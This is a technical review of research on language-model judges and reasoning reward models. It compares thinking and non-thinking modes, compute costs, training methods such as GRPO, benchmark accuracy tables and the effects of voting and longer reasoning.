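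The Reasoning figures do not quite match the main results. They imply that the judge was right 81.6% of the time with thinking off, not 77.1%. That would reduce the gain from 19 points to about 15, which is still large.

These figures also show the largest possible gain in accuracy from choosing the better mode for each pair. In Chat Hard, at least one mode was right 82.8% of the time, only 4 points more than with thinking always on. In Reasoning, the difference was less than 2 points. Choosing between modes is therefore useful mainly for saving computation on pairs where both give the same result. Zhang and colleagues found that the possible gain in accuracy shrinks as models grow, because larger judges are more often right without thinking.

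### Why the cost estimates differ

Jayarao and colleagues report that the 4B judge used 1.8 times as much compute with thinking on as with it off. Zhang and colleagues report about 6 times as much for the same model. Most of the difference comes from what each group counted.

A judge first reads the prompt and the two responses, then writes its reasoning and verdict. Jayarao and colleagues estimated the arithmetic operations in both stages. Suppose a judge reads L tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes T tokens. If the model has N layers and represents each token by d numbers, and r is the factor by which each layer temporarily expands that representation, then

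reading = N[(4 + 2r)Ld² + 2dL²]

writing = N[(4 + 2r)Td² + 2d(LT + T(T − 1)/2)]

The first part of each formula grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The second part covers attention, in which the model relates each token to others in the text, and it matters mainly for long texts. For shorter texts, the relative cost of thinking is therefore close to

(L + T with thinking on) / (L + T with thinking off)

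The judge reads the same text with thinking on or off, so including the computation for reading brings this ratio closer to 1. For Chat pairs, reading took 84% of the 4B judge's computation with thinking off. Thinking multiplied the computation for writing by 4.1 but the total by only 1.47. For Reasoning pairs, it multiplied the computation for writing by 7.3 and the total by 2.45.

Zhang and colleagues counted only the tokens that the judge generated. When they let the judge decide whether to think, it did so on more than 99% of pairs and generated 6.3 times as many tokens as with thinking off at 4B, and 6.4 times as many at 8B. Jayarao and colleagues' results for their 4B judge are roughly similar, since the part of their estimates that covers generating text is 4.9 times as large on average with thinking on. For the 1.7B judge, Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 19, while the same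 part of Jayarao and colleagues' estimates gives less than 5, and the method of counting can't explain that gap.

The ratio also depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues used other datasets too, and thinking multiplied the 4B judge's tokens by 3.4 on WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts, and by 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, a set of synthetic instructions.

Jayarao and colleagues list the same amount of compute for reading the input at all three model sizes, although a 4B model does far more arithmetic per token than a 0.6B one. The absolute numbers therefore can't be right for every model, but the ratios should be about right because the compute per token mostly cancels out.

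Total operations are a reasonable guide to the computing work, but the token count is a better guide to how long the user waits, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. Companies that sell access to models also usually charge more for tokens written than for tokens read. The eightfold estimate for seven examples may be too high in practice, because if every prompt starts with the same examples, a developer can store the results of reading them and reuse them for each new pair.

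### Judging images and text by one criterion at a time

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to multimodal judges, which take images as well as text, and to models several times larger. Its benchmark contains 425 prompts, each with two responses. The 299 open-ended prompts include requests to describe a picture or tell a story about it. The other 126 are problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics with diagrams and visual puzzles.

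Here the judge compares the responses on one criterion at a time, such as whether they invent details that are not in the image or how clearly they are written, whereas most benchmarks have it pick the better response overall. A story about a comic strip might win on vivid detail and lose on accuracy. Nine doctoral students in computer science supplied the labels. Three of them judged each criterion, and the researchers discarded cases of open disagreement. Agreement was fairly high, with an average kappa of 0.72 for open-ended tasks and 0.81 for verifiable ones.

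"Verifiable" here means that the problem's answer can be checked, not that the preference label can. Only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong were kept, so the judge had to compare the quality of the reasoning, including its logic, use of the image and concision, and could not succeed just by solving the problem. A gain from thinking on these pairs therefore shows something different from a gain on RewardBench's mathematics.

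The researchers tested two model families. InternVL3.5 uses the same weights with thinking on or off. Qwen3-VL comes as two separately trained models, one that thinks and one that does not, so its results also reflect differences in training. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the criteria, first without thinking and then with it.

| Judge | How the modes differ | Open-ended | Verifiable |
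|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Same weights | 59.1 / 61.0 | 62.0 / 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Separate models | 54.2 / 60.6 | 56.9 / 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Same weights | 65.4 / 65.1 | 71.4 / 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Separate models | 65.5 / 64.9 | 71.4 / 73.9 |

With thinking on, both 8B judges improved, especially on verifiable tasks. The larger judges barely changed on open-ended tasks, and on verifiable ones Qwen3-VL-32B gained 2.5 points while InternVL3.5-38B lost 1.6. Xiong and colleagues write that thinking helps both families more with verifiable tasks, but InternVL3.5-38B lost more on those than on open-ended ones. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points on the 1,000 open-ended judgments and 2.2 points on the 425 verifiable ones, so none of the changes in the larger judges is clearly different from zero.

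The clearest effect of thinking on the smaller judges was that they less often favoured the same response on every criterion. Xiong and colleagues looked at pairs for which people preferred one response on some criteria and the other response on others. Without thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B favoured different responses on at least two conflicting criteria in only 34% of the open-ended pairs and 36% of the verifiable ones. A judge that guessed separately on each criterion would do this at least half the time. The thinking version did it in 67% of the open-ended pairs and 83% of the verifiable ones.

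The researchers also measured how often a judge got both sides of a conflict right, since varied verdicts can still be wrong. Guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. Thinking raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 18% to 37% on open-ended tasks and from 19% to 51% on verifiable ones. InternVL3.5-8B improved less, from 25% to 32% and from 29% to 39% respectively. Thinking apparently helped these judges keep to the criterion in the prompt instead of forming one overall impression, even on tasks without a right answer.

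The larger judges handled such conflicts much better to begin with. Without thinking, InternVL3.5-38B got both sides right 36% of the time on open-ended tasks and 48% on verifiable ones. Thinking lowered the first figure to 34% and left the second at 48%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned to follow criteria, and that more thinking may amplify their biases. The losses are too small to be much evidence for or against amplified bias.

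### Do the results hold for frontier models?

These judges are much smaller than the frontier models that developers often use for grading, and the studies suggest different effects of model size on the benefit from thinking. In Multi-Crit, most of the benefit disappeared between 8B and the larger models. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the gain was 8.3 points at 1.7B, 4.5 at 4B and 5.7 at 8B.

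Percentage-point gains can mislead when comparing model sizes, because a better judge has fewer errors left to correct. Thinking removed 28% of the errors made with thinking off at 1.7B, 25% at 4B and 32% at 8B. In Jayarao and colleagues' four-category averages, the share rose from 21% at 0.6B to 32% at 1.7B and 51% at 4B. By this measure, there is no sign that thinking becomes less useful in text-only judging as models get larger, at least up to 8B.

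Differences between the benchmarks probably explain much of the contrast. RewardBench contains many mathematics and coding pairs with one correct response, and a more capable model can use its thinking to solve more of them. Multi-Crit's labels are people's preferences, even for verifiable problems, and thinking may add little once a model reliably follows the criterion.

Xiong and colleagues' scores for OpenAI's models are consistent with this, although they compare different models rather than two modes of one. On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o, which does not think before it answers, scored 69.6%, about the same as the thinking models o4-mini (69.7%), o3 (69.2%) and GPT-5 (68.5%). On verifiable tasks, GPT-4o scored 69.8%, well below o4-mini (80.9%), o3 (77.9%) and GPT-5 (77.4%). The researchers had also removed pairs on which GPT-4o and two other judges all agreed, which probably lowered GPT-4o's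 scores by taking out pairs that were easy for it.

A frontier judge will probably gain little from thinking on pairs as easy as those in RewardBench, because it will get most of them right without it. The gain should be larger on problems that it can solve only by working through them, and these get harder as models improve. The effect on open-ended tasks is less clear. The best evidence comes from two judges with 32B and 38B parameters, whose accuracy changed by less than a point, but a test of that size could have missed a real gain of two or three points.

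## Reward models trained to reason before scoring

The thinking judges in the previous section had learned to reason mainly by solving problems. Since April 2025, several groups have trained models to reason specifically about which response is better. Most of them report higher average accuracy than scalar reward models, but the results vary widely between benchmarks. The models compared also differ in size, training data and labels. A few experiments control for this by training the same model on the same data with and without reasoning. In the best-controlled one, reasoning greatly improved accuracy on mathematics and code and had small, mixed effects on other tasks.

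### How a scalar model learns

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response A is better depends only on the difference between the two scores. The formula given earlier is the same as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

During training, the model scores a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

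If the scores are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The strength of the correction is 1 − P, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. When a pair is mislabeled, the correction is strongest if the model confidently prefers the response that is actually better.

A scalar model reads the response once and outputs a number, so it can't write down an intermediate result and check it. It can also reduce its training loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, even one unrelated to quality. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in a widely used preference dataset from Skywork. In about 30% of the data, every rejected response contained a formatting marker that no chosen response did. They left that part out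 of their own training data because a model trained on it could learn to score responses by the marker.

### How a judge learns to reason

Preference datasets record which response is better but not why, so they contain no reasoning for a judge to imitate. Most groups therefore use reinforcement learning and reward the judge for reaching the right verdict.

1. The judge reads a request and two responses and writes several separate judgments, each with its own reasoning and verdict. Chen and colleagues used seven per pair.
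2. A program extracts each verdict and compares it with the label. A match earns 1 and a mismatch −1 (or 0 in some systems).
3. The training algorithm, usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the others for the same pair: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update to the weights makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty usually keeps the judge from moving too far from the model it started as.

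If five of seven judgments of a pair are right, the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.58. If the judgments are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

The reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct. A judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing, so training often rewards bad reasoning. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely produces the correct number. Good reasoning should still earn more reward over many pairs, but the training signal is weaker than in mathematics.

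Another method, Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization, keeps the scalar model's probability formula and treats the reasoning as an unobserved variable. The data show which response won but not the chain of reasoning c that should lead there, so the probability is an average over the chains that the judge might write:

P(A over B) = Σ P(c) × σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

The loss is again −log p, where p is the probability that the judge picks the labelled winner. Training on this loss divides the update for each pair by p, so a pair with p = 0.1 gets nine times the weight of a pair with p = 0.9. GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards in effect divides by √(p(1 − p)), which gives those two pairs equal weight. The log loss therefore gives relatively more weight than GRPO does to pairs that the judge usually gets wrong, which is useful if the pairs are difficult and harmful if their labels are wrong.

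### What the judge writes before its verdict

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The model first writes principles for judging responses to the request, then critiques each response against them and scores it from 1 to 10. In training, it receives a reward only if it gives the best response the highest score.

Before training the model, the researchers tested whether principles help. GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Gemma's rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, GPT-4o reached 77.8% and Gemma 68.0%. These last two figures overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because choosing the principles required knowing the answers. In the finished model, removing the principles but keeping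 the critiques lowered average accuracy over four benchmarks from 69.9% to 67.5%.

RM-R1 first classifies a request as "reasoning" (checkable) or "chat" (open-ended). For a reasoning request, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its solution. For a chat request, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion, explains the weights, and then applies the rubric to the responses.

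In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two chatbots answer a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A lists eleven symptoms without explanation, and chatbot B explains seven. A version of the judge trained without example reasoning gave relevance 40% of the weight, left out accuracy, and chose A for its long, clear list. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% and chose B, the labelled answer. Its evaluation marked A down for including "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", which it described as not typical of the disease. The second rubric is better suited to a medical question, but vision loss is a recognised complication, so one of the criticisms is doubtful. A judgment like this would still earn the full reward in training, because the verdict is right.

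Branch-and-rethink, which Jiao and colleagues introduced in October 2025, divides the judgment into two passes. In the first, the judge picks the few aspects that matter most for the request, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads the responses to check those problems. This is meant to keep the judge from giving every criterion only a little attention. The reward again depends on the final verdict, along with a format check.

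*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) prescribes much less about how its judge, RRM, should reason. The judge gets a general prompt that lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and training rewards only the verdict. To see how training changed the reasoning, the researchers counted words typical of different reasoning patterns. Signs of self-checking appeared in 63% of the 32B judge's outputs, against 53% for the model it started from, and signs of comparison rose from 85% to 90%. Signs of breaking a problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. The judge apparently learned to spend less of its reasoning on solving the problem and more on comparing answers.

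### Giving the judge examples to start from

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only reasoning a model already sometimes produces. Many groups therefore begin with supervised training on example judgments.

Liu and colleagues had existing models judge pairs of responses with known labels and kept the judgments that reached the right verdict. They dropped pairs that the model got right every time, because those were too easy. For difficult pairs, they also told the model which response was better and asked for a judgment. With this hint, the model did not need to work out the answer, so it sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Skipping this stage lowered the final average by only 1.2 points.

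Chen and colleagues instead took examples from stronger models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged just under 9,000 pairs and got about a quarter of them wrong, mostly hard chat items. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the failed judgments with the correct answers and had it write new reasoning. They trained the judge on this set, then used reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent for a 32B Qwen2.5 model as they added each part of the method.

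| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and sorting of requests | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With example judgments first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, though it provided 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained and the more elaborate parts added less than a point each. The example judgments may matter more for stability. A 14B model's reward rose smoothly when it was trained with them, but dropped sharply near the end of training without them.

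*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer examples. The researchers started with 10,000 pairs from the Skywork data and kept 1,496 that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. Removing near-duplicates left 870, and a check for accuracy left 707. DeepSeek-R1, a large thinking model, wrote judgments for these pairs. The researchers deleted its long reasoning and kept only the explanation that followed, because they expected that finding one decisive factor would be enough for most judgments. *Think-J* therefore trains a judge to write something closer to a short explanation than to extended thinking.

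They trained the judge further in two ways. One was GRPO, with an extra reward for estimating how much better the preferred response is, on a scale from 1 to 3. The other used a second model, which they told to argue for the wrong verdict when the judge was right and for the right verdict when the judge was wrong. The judge then learned to favour the correct argument of the two.

RRM did without example judgments because it started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning.

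### Making labels for open-ended requests

Rewarding a model for correct verdicts requires pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. For a mathematics problem, a developer can pair a right answer with a wrong one. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted equally definite labels for open-ended requests, without paying people to supply them.

The researchers took 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, a language model wrote an altered version and answered that version. For example, if a user asked for a three-day family itinerary in Rome, the altered prompt might ask for a weekend itinerary for a couple. Even if this answer is well written, it should be a worse reply to the original prompt than one written for that prompt. The researchers added 5,000 mathematics prompts, with wrong answers sampled from a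 model. They used these 22,000 pairs to train Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B).

The labels are easy to produce, but they mostly indicate whether a response answers the question asked. The judge doesn't learn from them how to choose between two relevant replies of different quality, which is the usual difficulty in open-ended judging. The training also suits RewardBench, because many rejected responses in its Chat Hard category fail to answer the question asked, like those in the training pairs. The 8B model's accuracy in that category rose from 46.1% to 80.3%. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a different algorithm, reached 84.0%.

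The judges improved much less at predicting real users' votes. On PPE Preference, the 8B judge improved from 56.4% to 60.3% and the 70B judge from 65.9% to 66.3%. With about 10,000 items, the 70B judge's gain is smaller than one standard error. Individual votes are noisy labels, which makes any true gain look smaller, but the 70B judge improved by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness. It gained 12.9 points on MATH, 6.9 on the general knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro and 4.7 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

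J1's reasoning is also fairly short, settling at about 500 tokens for the 8B pairwise judge during training. In the version presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a 32B Qwen judge trained for both pairwise and pointwise judging. They report that it beats o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

RRM trained its judge on about 420,000 pairs of answers. A program labelled 180,000 of them by comparing the answers with a known solution. GPT-4o labelled another 80,000, so on those the judge learned to agree with GPT-4o. The rest came from existing preference datasets.

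### Scores against scalar models

The next table compares single-pass accuracy in per cent. The figures for RM-R1, DeepSeek-GRM and the scalar models come from Chen and colleagues, and the others come from the papers that introduced each model. A dash means the source gives no result for that benchmark.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
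| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Scalar | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| RM-R1-7B, from a thinking model | Reasoning | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, from an ordinary model | Reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Reasoning | 86.0 | – | 69.0 |
| Think-J-32B | Reasoning | 90.5 | 79.8 | – |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning | 91.2 | – | – |
| RM-R1-32B, from a thinking model | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
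| RM-R1-32B, from an ordinary model | Reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| J1-70B | Reasoning | 93.3 | 82.7 | – |

Scalar models do best on RewardBench. INF-ORM leads J1-70B by almost two points, and Skywork's 8B model beats every reasoning model in the table except J1-70B. Chen and colleagues flag Skywork's results for possible contamination, meaning test items may have leaked into the training data. On RM-Bench, reasoning models do best, and all those with at least 32 billion parameters lead the scalar models by eight points or more.

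RewardBench's Reasoning category explains some of the contrast. INF-ORM scores 99.1% there, but only 65.6% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs and 56.8% on its code pairs. A model that could find errors in solutions shouldn't fall so far. On RewardBench, a scalar model can succeed by recognising who wrote the solution, which RM-Bench's design makes harder. The 32B RM-R1 that started from a thinking model scores 96.8% in RewardBench's Reasoning category. It falls much less on RM-Bench, to 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code. On the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scores 76.7% and INF-ORM scores 44.8%.

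INF-ORM and RM-R1 score nearly the same on RM-Bench's safety pairs, at 94.8% and 95.4%. RM-R1 leads on the chat pairs, 74.2% to 66.3%, but those pairs test whether a model catches inserted factual errors rather than testing its taste.

Small reasoning reward models do poorly overall. The 7B RM-R1 built from a thinking model scores 83.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, far above any scalar model that Chen and colleagues tested, but only 55.1% on RMB's everyday requests. DeepSeek built its starting model from a mathematics-specialised Qwen, which may explain part of the gap. The other 7B version scores more evenly, but it averages 73.9% over the three benchmarks, against 77.5% for Skywork's 8B scalar model. RRM-7B scores 82.2% on RewardBench, ten points below the same Skywork model. At this size, a developer who wants one reward model for all kinds of requests would do better with a good scalar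 model.

### Why a higher score need not come from reasoning

The two 32B versions of RM-R1 show how much the starting model matters. Both reason before giving a verdict and were trained with reinforcement learning on preference data, but one was built from an ordinary instruction-following model and the other from a thinking model. The version built from the thinking model scores 11.6 points higher on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs and 3.2 points lower on RMB. Both gaps are larger than many of the gaps between reasoning and scalar models in the table.

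Seeing both responses together also helps, because a judge can then look for how they differ. Liu and colleagues trained two scalar models from Gemma-2-27B on the same data. The model that saw both responses scored 87.1% on RewardBench, while the one that saw a single response at a time scored 81.7%. The first model did not reason, but it still scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM, which reached 86.0%.

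Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even for the same model. Whitehouse and colleagues report 90.6% for DeepSeek-R1 on RewardBench, while *Reward Reasoning Model* reports 84.9%. Most of the gap comes from Safety (86.4% versus 73.3%) and Chat Hard (83.6% versus 73.7%). A difference in prompts is a likely cause, because judging a refusal depends heavily on how the prompt defines a good response. A two-point lead over a score copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

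### The same model and data, with and without reasoning

*Reward Reasoning Model* contains the most direct test. The researchers trained a second judge, DirectJudge, from the same base models and data as RRM, but taught it to give its verdict immediately. Both judges see both responses. The table shows their RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
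|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Reasoning before scoring raised accuracy in the Reasoning category by 10.5 points at 7B and by 7.4 at 32B, where it removed about four-fifths of the errors. In the other three categories, it raised accuracy in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the rest. The two largest losses were 4.8 points in Safety at 7B (about 2.5 standard errors) and 4.0 points in Chat Hard at 32B (about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance). On PandaLM Test, where people compared responses for qualities such as clarity and formality, reasoning added 2.6 points at 7B and 2.1 at 32B.

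DeepSeek had trained the base models to think before answering, so making them answer immediately may have biased the comparison against DirectJudge. But that should lower its accuracy everywhere, whereas its losses are concentrated in mathematics and code.

Chen and colleagues also compared RM-R1 with the same 32B Qwen2.5 model trained to give only the verdict. RM-R1 scored 0.5 points higher on RewardBench (91.4% against 90.9%), 3.7 higher on RM-Bench (79.1% against 75.4%) and 7.1 higher on RMB (73.0% against 65.9%). Reasoning may not account for the whole gain, because RM-R1 also learned from judgments by Claude and o3 and went through reinforcement learning, while the other model had ordinary supervised training. However, a model trained first on those judgments and then on verdicts alone averaged 77.8%, against 77.4% for verdicts alone, so the example judgments helped little unless the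 judge kept writing out its reasoning.

The large gain on RMB is surprising because RMB covers everyday requests as well as checkable problems. DeepSeek-GRM shows the same pattern when compared with scalar models that use the same base model and compatible data.

| Model, from Gemma-2-27B | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, one response at a time | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
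| Scalar, both responses together | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |

DeepSeek-GRM beats both scalar models on RMB by almost 11 points but scores below both on the votes of real users. RMB's labels come from GPT-4, and a judge that writes out criteria and a critique may reach verdicts more like GPT-4's. GPT-4o has the best RMB score in Chen and colleagues' results, 73.8%. Alternatively, training a model to output only a number may damage its general judgment. An ordinary generative judge that Liu and colleagues trained from Gemma on compatible data scored 64.8% on RMB, well above both scalar models. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. With human labels, the advantage is absent on the real-user votes and small on PandaLM Test.

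On PPE Correctness, DeepSeek-GRM trails the ordinary scalar model by 6.9 points and is only one point better than the ordinary generative judge trained from the same Gemma model. This is the main evidence against the view that reasoning always helps on checkable tasks. DeepSeek-GRM's principles and critiques may be the wrong kind of reasoning for these questions. RM-R1 and RRM can work through a solution, whereas a list of criteria such as clarity and correctness doesn't show which of two answers to a physics problem is right. It may also matter that Gemma-2 was not a thinking model.

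Huang and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. They trained a Bradley–Terry scalar model and Think-J from each of two small models, using two preference datasets. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the scalar model, then for Think-J.

| Base model and data | Overall | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 79.7 / 81.1 | 85.2 / 75.6 | 79.3 / 84.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 83.9 / 84.1 | 91.8 / 77.8 | 81.2 / 90.3 |
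| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 79.0 / 82.0 | 76.9 / 79.8 | 87.0 / 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.3 / 85.3 | 61.4 / 80.4 | 85.0 / 85.9 |

Think-J has the better overall score every time, but Huang and colleagues report the better of its two training methods in each case, which gives it an advantage over a baseline with one attempt. With Llama, the scalar model is 10 and 14 points ahead in Reasoning, the category where RRM gained most. Think-J's explanations are short, which probably limits what it can calculate. The scalar model's score in that category also ranges from 61% to 92% depending on the base model and the data. Such a wide range would be surprising if the category measured the ability to check a proof or program, so some of the models may have picked up a difference in style instead.

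Chance differences between training runs also add uncertainty. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one 8B judge with rewards of 1 and 0 and another with 1 and −1. Standard GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives both schemes the same advantages. The two judges should therefore differ only by chance, unless the researchers' version of the algorithm departs from the standard one. Their accuracy differed by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 2.6 on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that tests detailed instructions. RM-R1's gain of 3.7 points on RM-Bench could therefore be due to chance, but RRM's gains of 7 and 10 points in RewardBench's Reasoning category are much too large for that.

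## Longer reasoning, more votes and higher effort settings

Most of the accuracy figures for trained reward models come from a single judgment of each pair. A developer can use more compute per verdict without retraining the judge, either by having it reason longer or by collecting several independent judgments of the same responses and taking a vote. One way to lengthen the reasoning is to raise the judge's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The separate judgments can run in parallel, so they use more compute but add little delay, while longer reasoning increases both.

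A judge that reasons for longer may find a mistake it would otherwise miss, whereas voting only makes it more consistent in reaching the verdict it already tends to reach. In the experiments below, voting usually added 0.5 to 3 points of accuracy, while extra reasoning added 0 to 12.

### Votes in two reward models

Liu and colleagues combined DeepSeek-GRM's judgments by adding up the scores. With 32 judgments, a response's total can range from 32 to 320, so responses that would tie on a ten-point scale usually get different totals. The model writes new principles for every judgment, and the researchers shuffled the order of the responses each time so that a bias towards one position would tend to cancel out.

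They also trained a scalar reward model to filter the votes. It reads each judgment and predicts whether the judgment's scores favour the right response. Only the half of the judgments with the highest predictions count. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE.

| Judgments per item | All judgments count | Only the best half count |
|---|---|---|
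| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The first eight judgments bring most of the gain. But the table overstates the benefit of voting, because the single judgment in the first row came from random sampling, which voting needs to get varied judgments. When the model instead chose its most likely next token at every step, one judgment scored 69.9%. Over that baseline, 32 votes add 1.1 points, and 32 votes with the filter add 2.9. The filter matters more than the voting, since using it to pick one of the 32 judgments gave 71.5%, slightly better than an unfiltered vote of all 32.

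The gains varied by benchmark. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 86.0% with one judgment to 88.5% with 32, and to 90.4% with the filter. With plain voting, the 27-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way and ran once. On RMB, 32 votes left accuracy at 69.0%, and the filter added 1.3 points. On PPE Correctness, even the filtered votes reached only 63.2%, below the 66.7% of the scalar model built from the same base.

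Voting also requires scores that differ between runs. Liu and colleagues tried it on a hybrid model, which writes a critique and then outputs a separate score. Eight runs produced quite different critiques but nearly the same scores, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

RRM, the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, picks a winner instead of giving scores, so its judgments can be combined by majority vote. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, first with one judgment and then with voting.

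| Test | Votes | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 82.2 / 84.8 | 91.2 / 91.9 |
| PandaLM Test | 16 | 72.9 / 75.9 | 78.8 / 80.2 |
| PPE, general knowledge | 5 | 66.5 / 68.3 | 80.5 / 81.3 |
| PPE, mathematics | 5 | 88.0 / 90.5 | 94.3 / 95.4 |
| PPE, difficult science | 5 | 57.9 / 58.3 | 67.4 / 68.4 |

Voting helped every time, and it helped the smaller judge more in four of the five tests. Within RewardBench, the 7B judge gained about 4 points in both Chat and Reasoning, where it was already right almost nine times in ten. It gained 1.1 points in Chat Hard and 0.6 in Safety, where it made more mistakes.

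Extra judgments add little accuracy when a judge has to choose among many answers. RRM compares two responses at a time, so the researchers tried two ways of picking the best of eight answers to a mathematics problem. A knockout tournament takes 7 comparisons. A round robin, which compares every pair of answers and converts the results into Elo ratings, takes 28. With RRM-7B as the judge, the knockout with one vote per comparison picked a correct answer for 88.2% of problems. The round robin with eight votes per comparison reached 88.8% but needed 224 judgments, 32 times as many.

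### Why voting levels off

Suppose a judge is right 9 times in 10 on 70% of the items and only 2 times in 10 on the other 30%. If M(p) is the probability that most of the votes are right when each vote is right with probability p, then

accuracy = 0.7 × M(0.9) + 0.3 × M(0.2)

A hypothetical judge has a 90% chance of being right on each of the easier items, which make up 70% of a test, and a 20% chance on each of the harder ones. With one vote, it gets 69% of all items right on average. With a majority of three independent votes, it gets 97.2% of the easier items right but only 10.4% of the harder ones, for a total of 71.2%. As the number of votes grows further, the total approaches 70%, because the majority is right on nearly all of the easier items and wrong on nearly all of the harder ones.

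Voting removes random error but not systematic error. As votes accumulate, the majority verdict on each item becomes the one the judge gives most often, so accuracy approaches the share of items on which the judge is right more often than wrong. Accuracy can fall slightly along the way, as it does here after three votes, because voting also removes correct verdicts that the judge reached by chance on hard items. RRM-7B's results in Chat Hard and Safety fit this pattern, since a judge that misunderstands a trick question or a refusal policy will probably misunderstand it again on the next run.

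A filter can get past this limit because it adds a second judgment. On the harder items, wrong votes outnumber right ones by four to one. A filter that is four times as likely to keep a right vote as a wrong one would make the split even, and a better filter would give right votes the majority. A longer chain can also get past the limit if it makes the judge more likely to be right on those items.

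### Cutting the reasoning short

*Reward Reasoning Model* tested the effect of length by limiting how many tokens its 7B, 14B and 32B judges could use for thinking. A judge that reached the limit had to stop reasoning and state a verdict within a small number of extra tokens. Higher limits improved accuracy on RewardBench at all three sizes.

This shows that a judge does worse if it has to stop reasoning before it has finished. The researchers did not make a judge continue after it was ready to answer, so their result is little evidence of whether more reasoning would help at that point.

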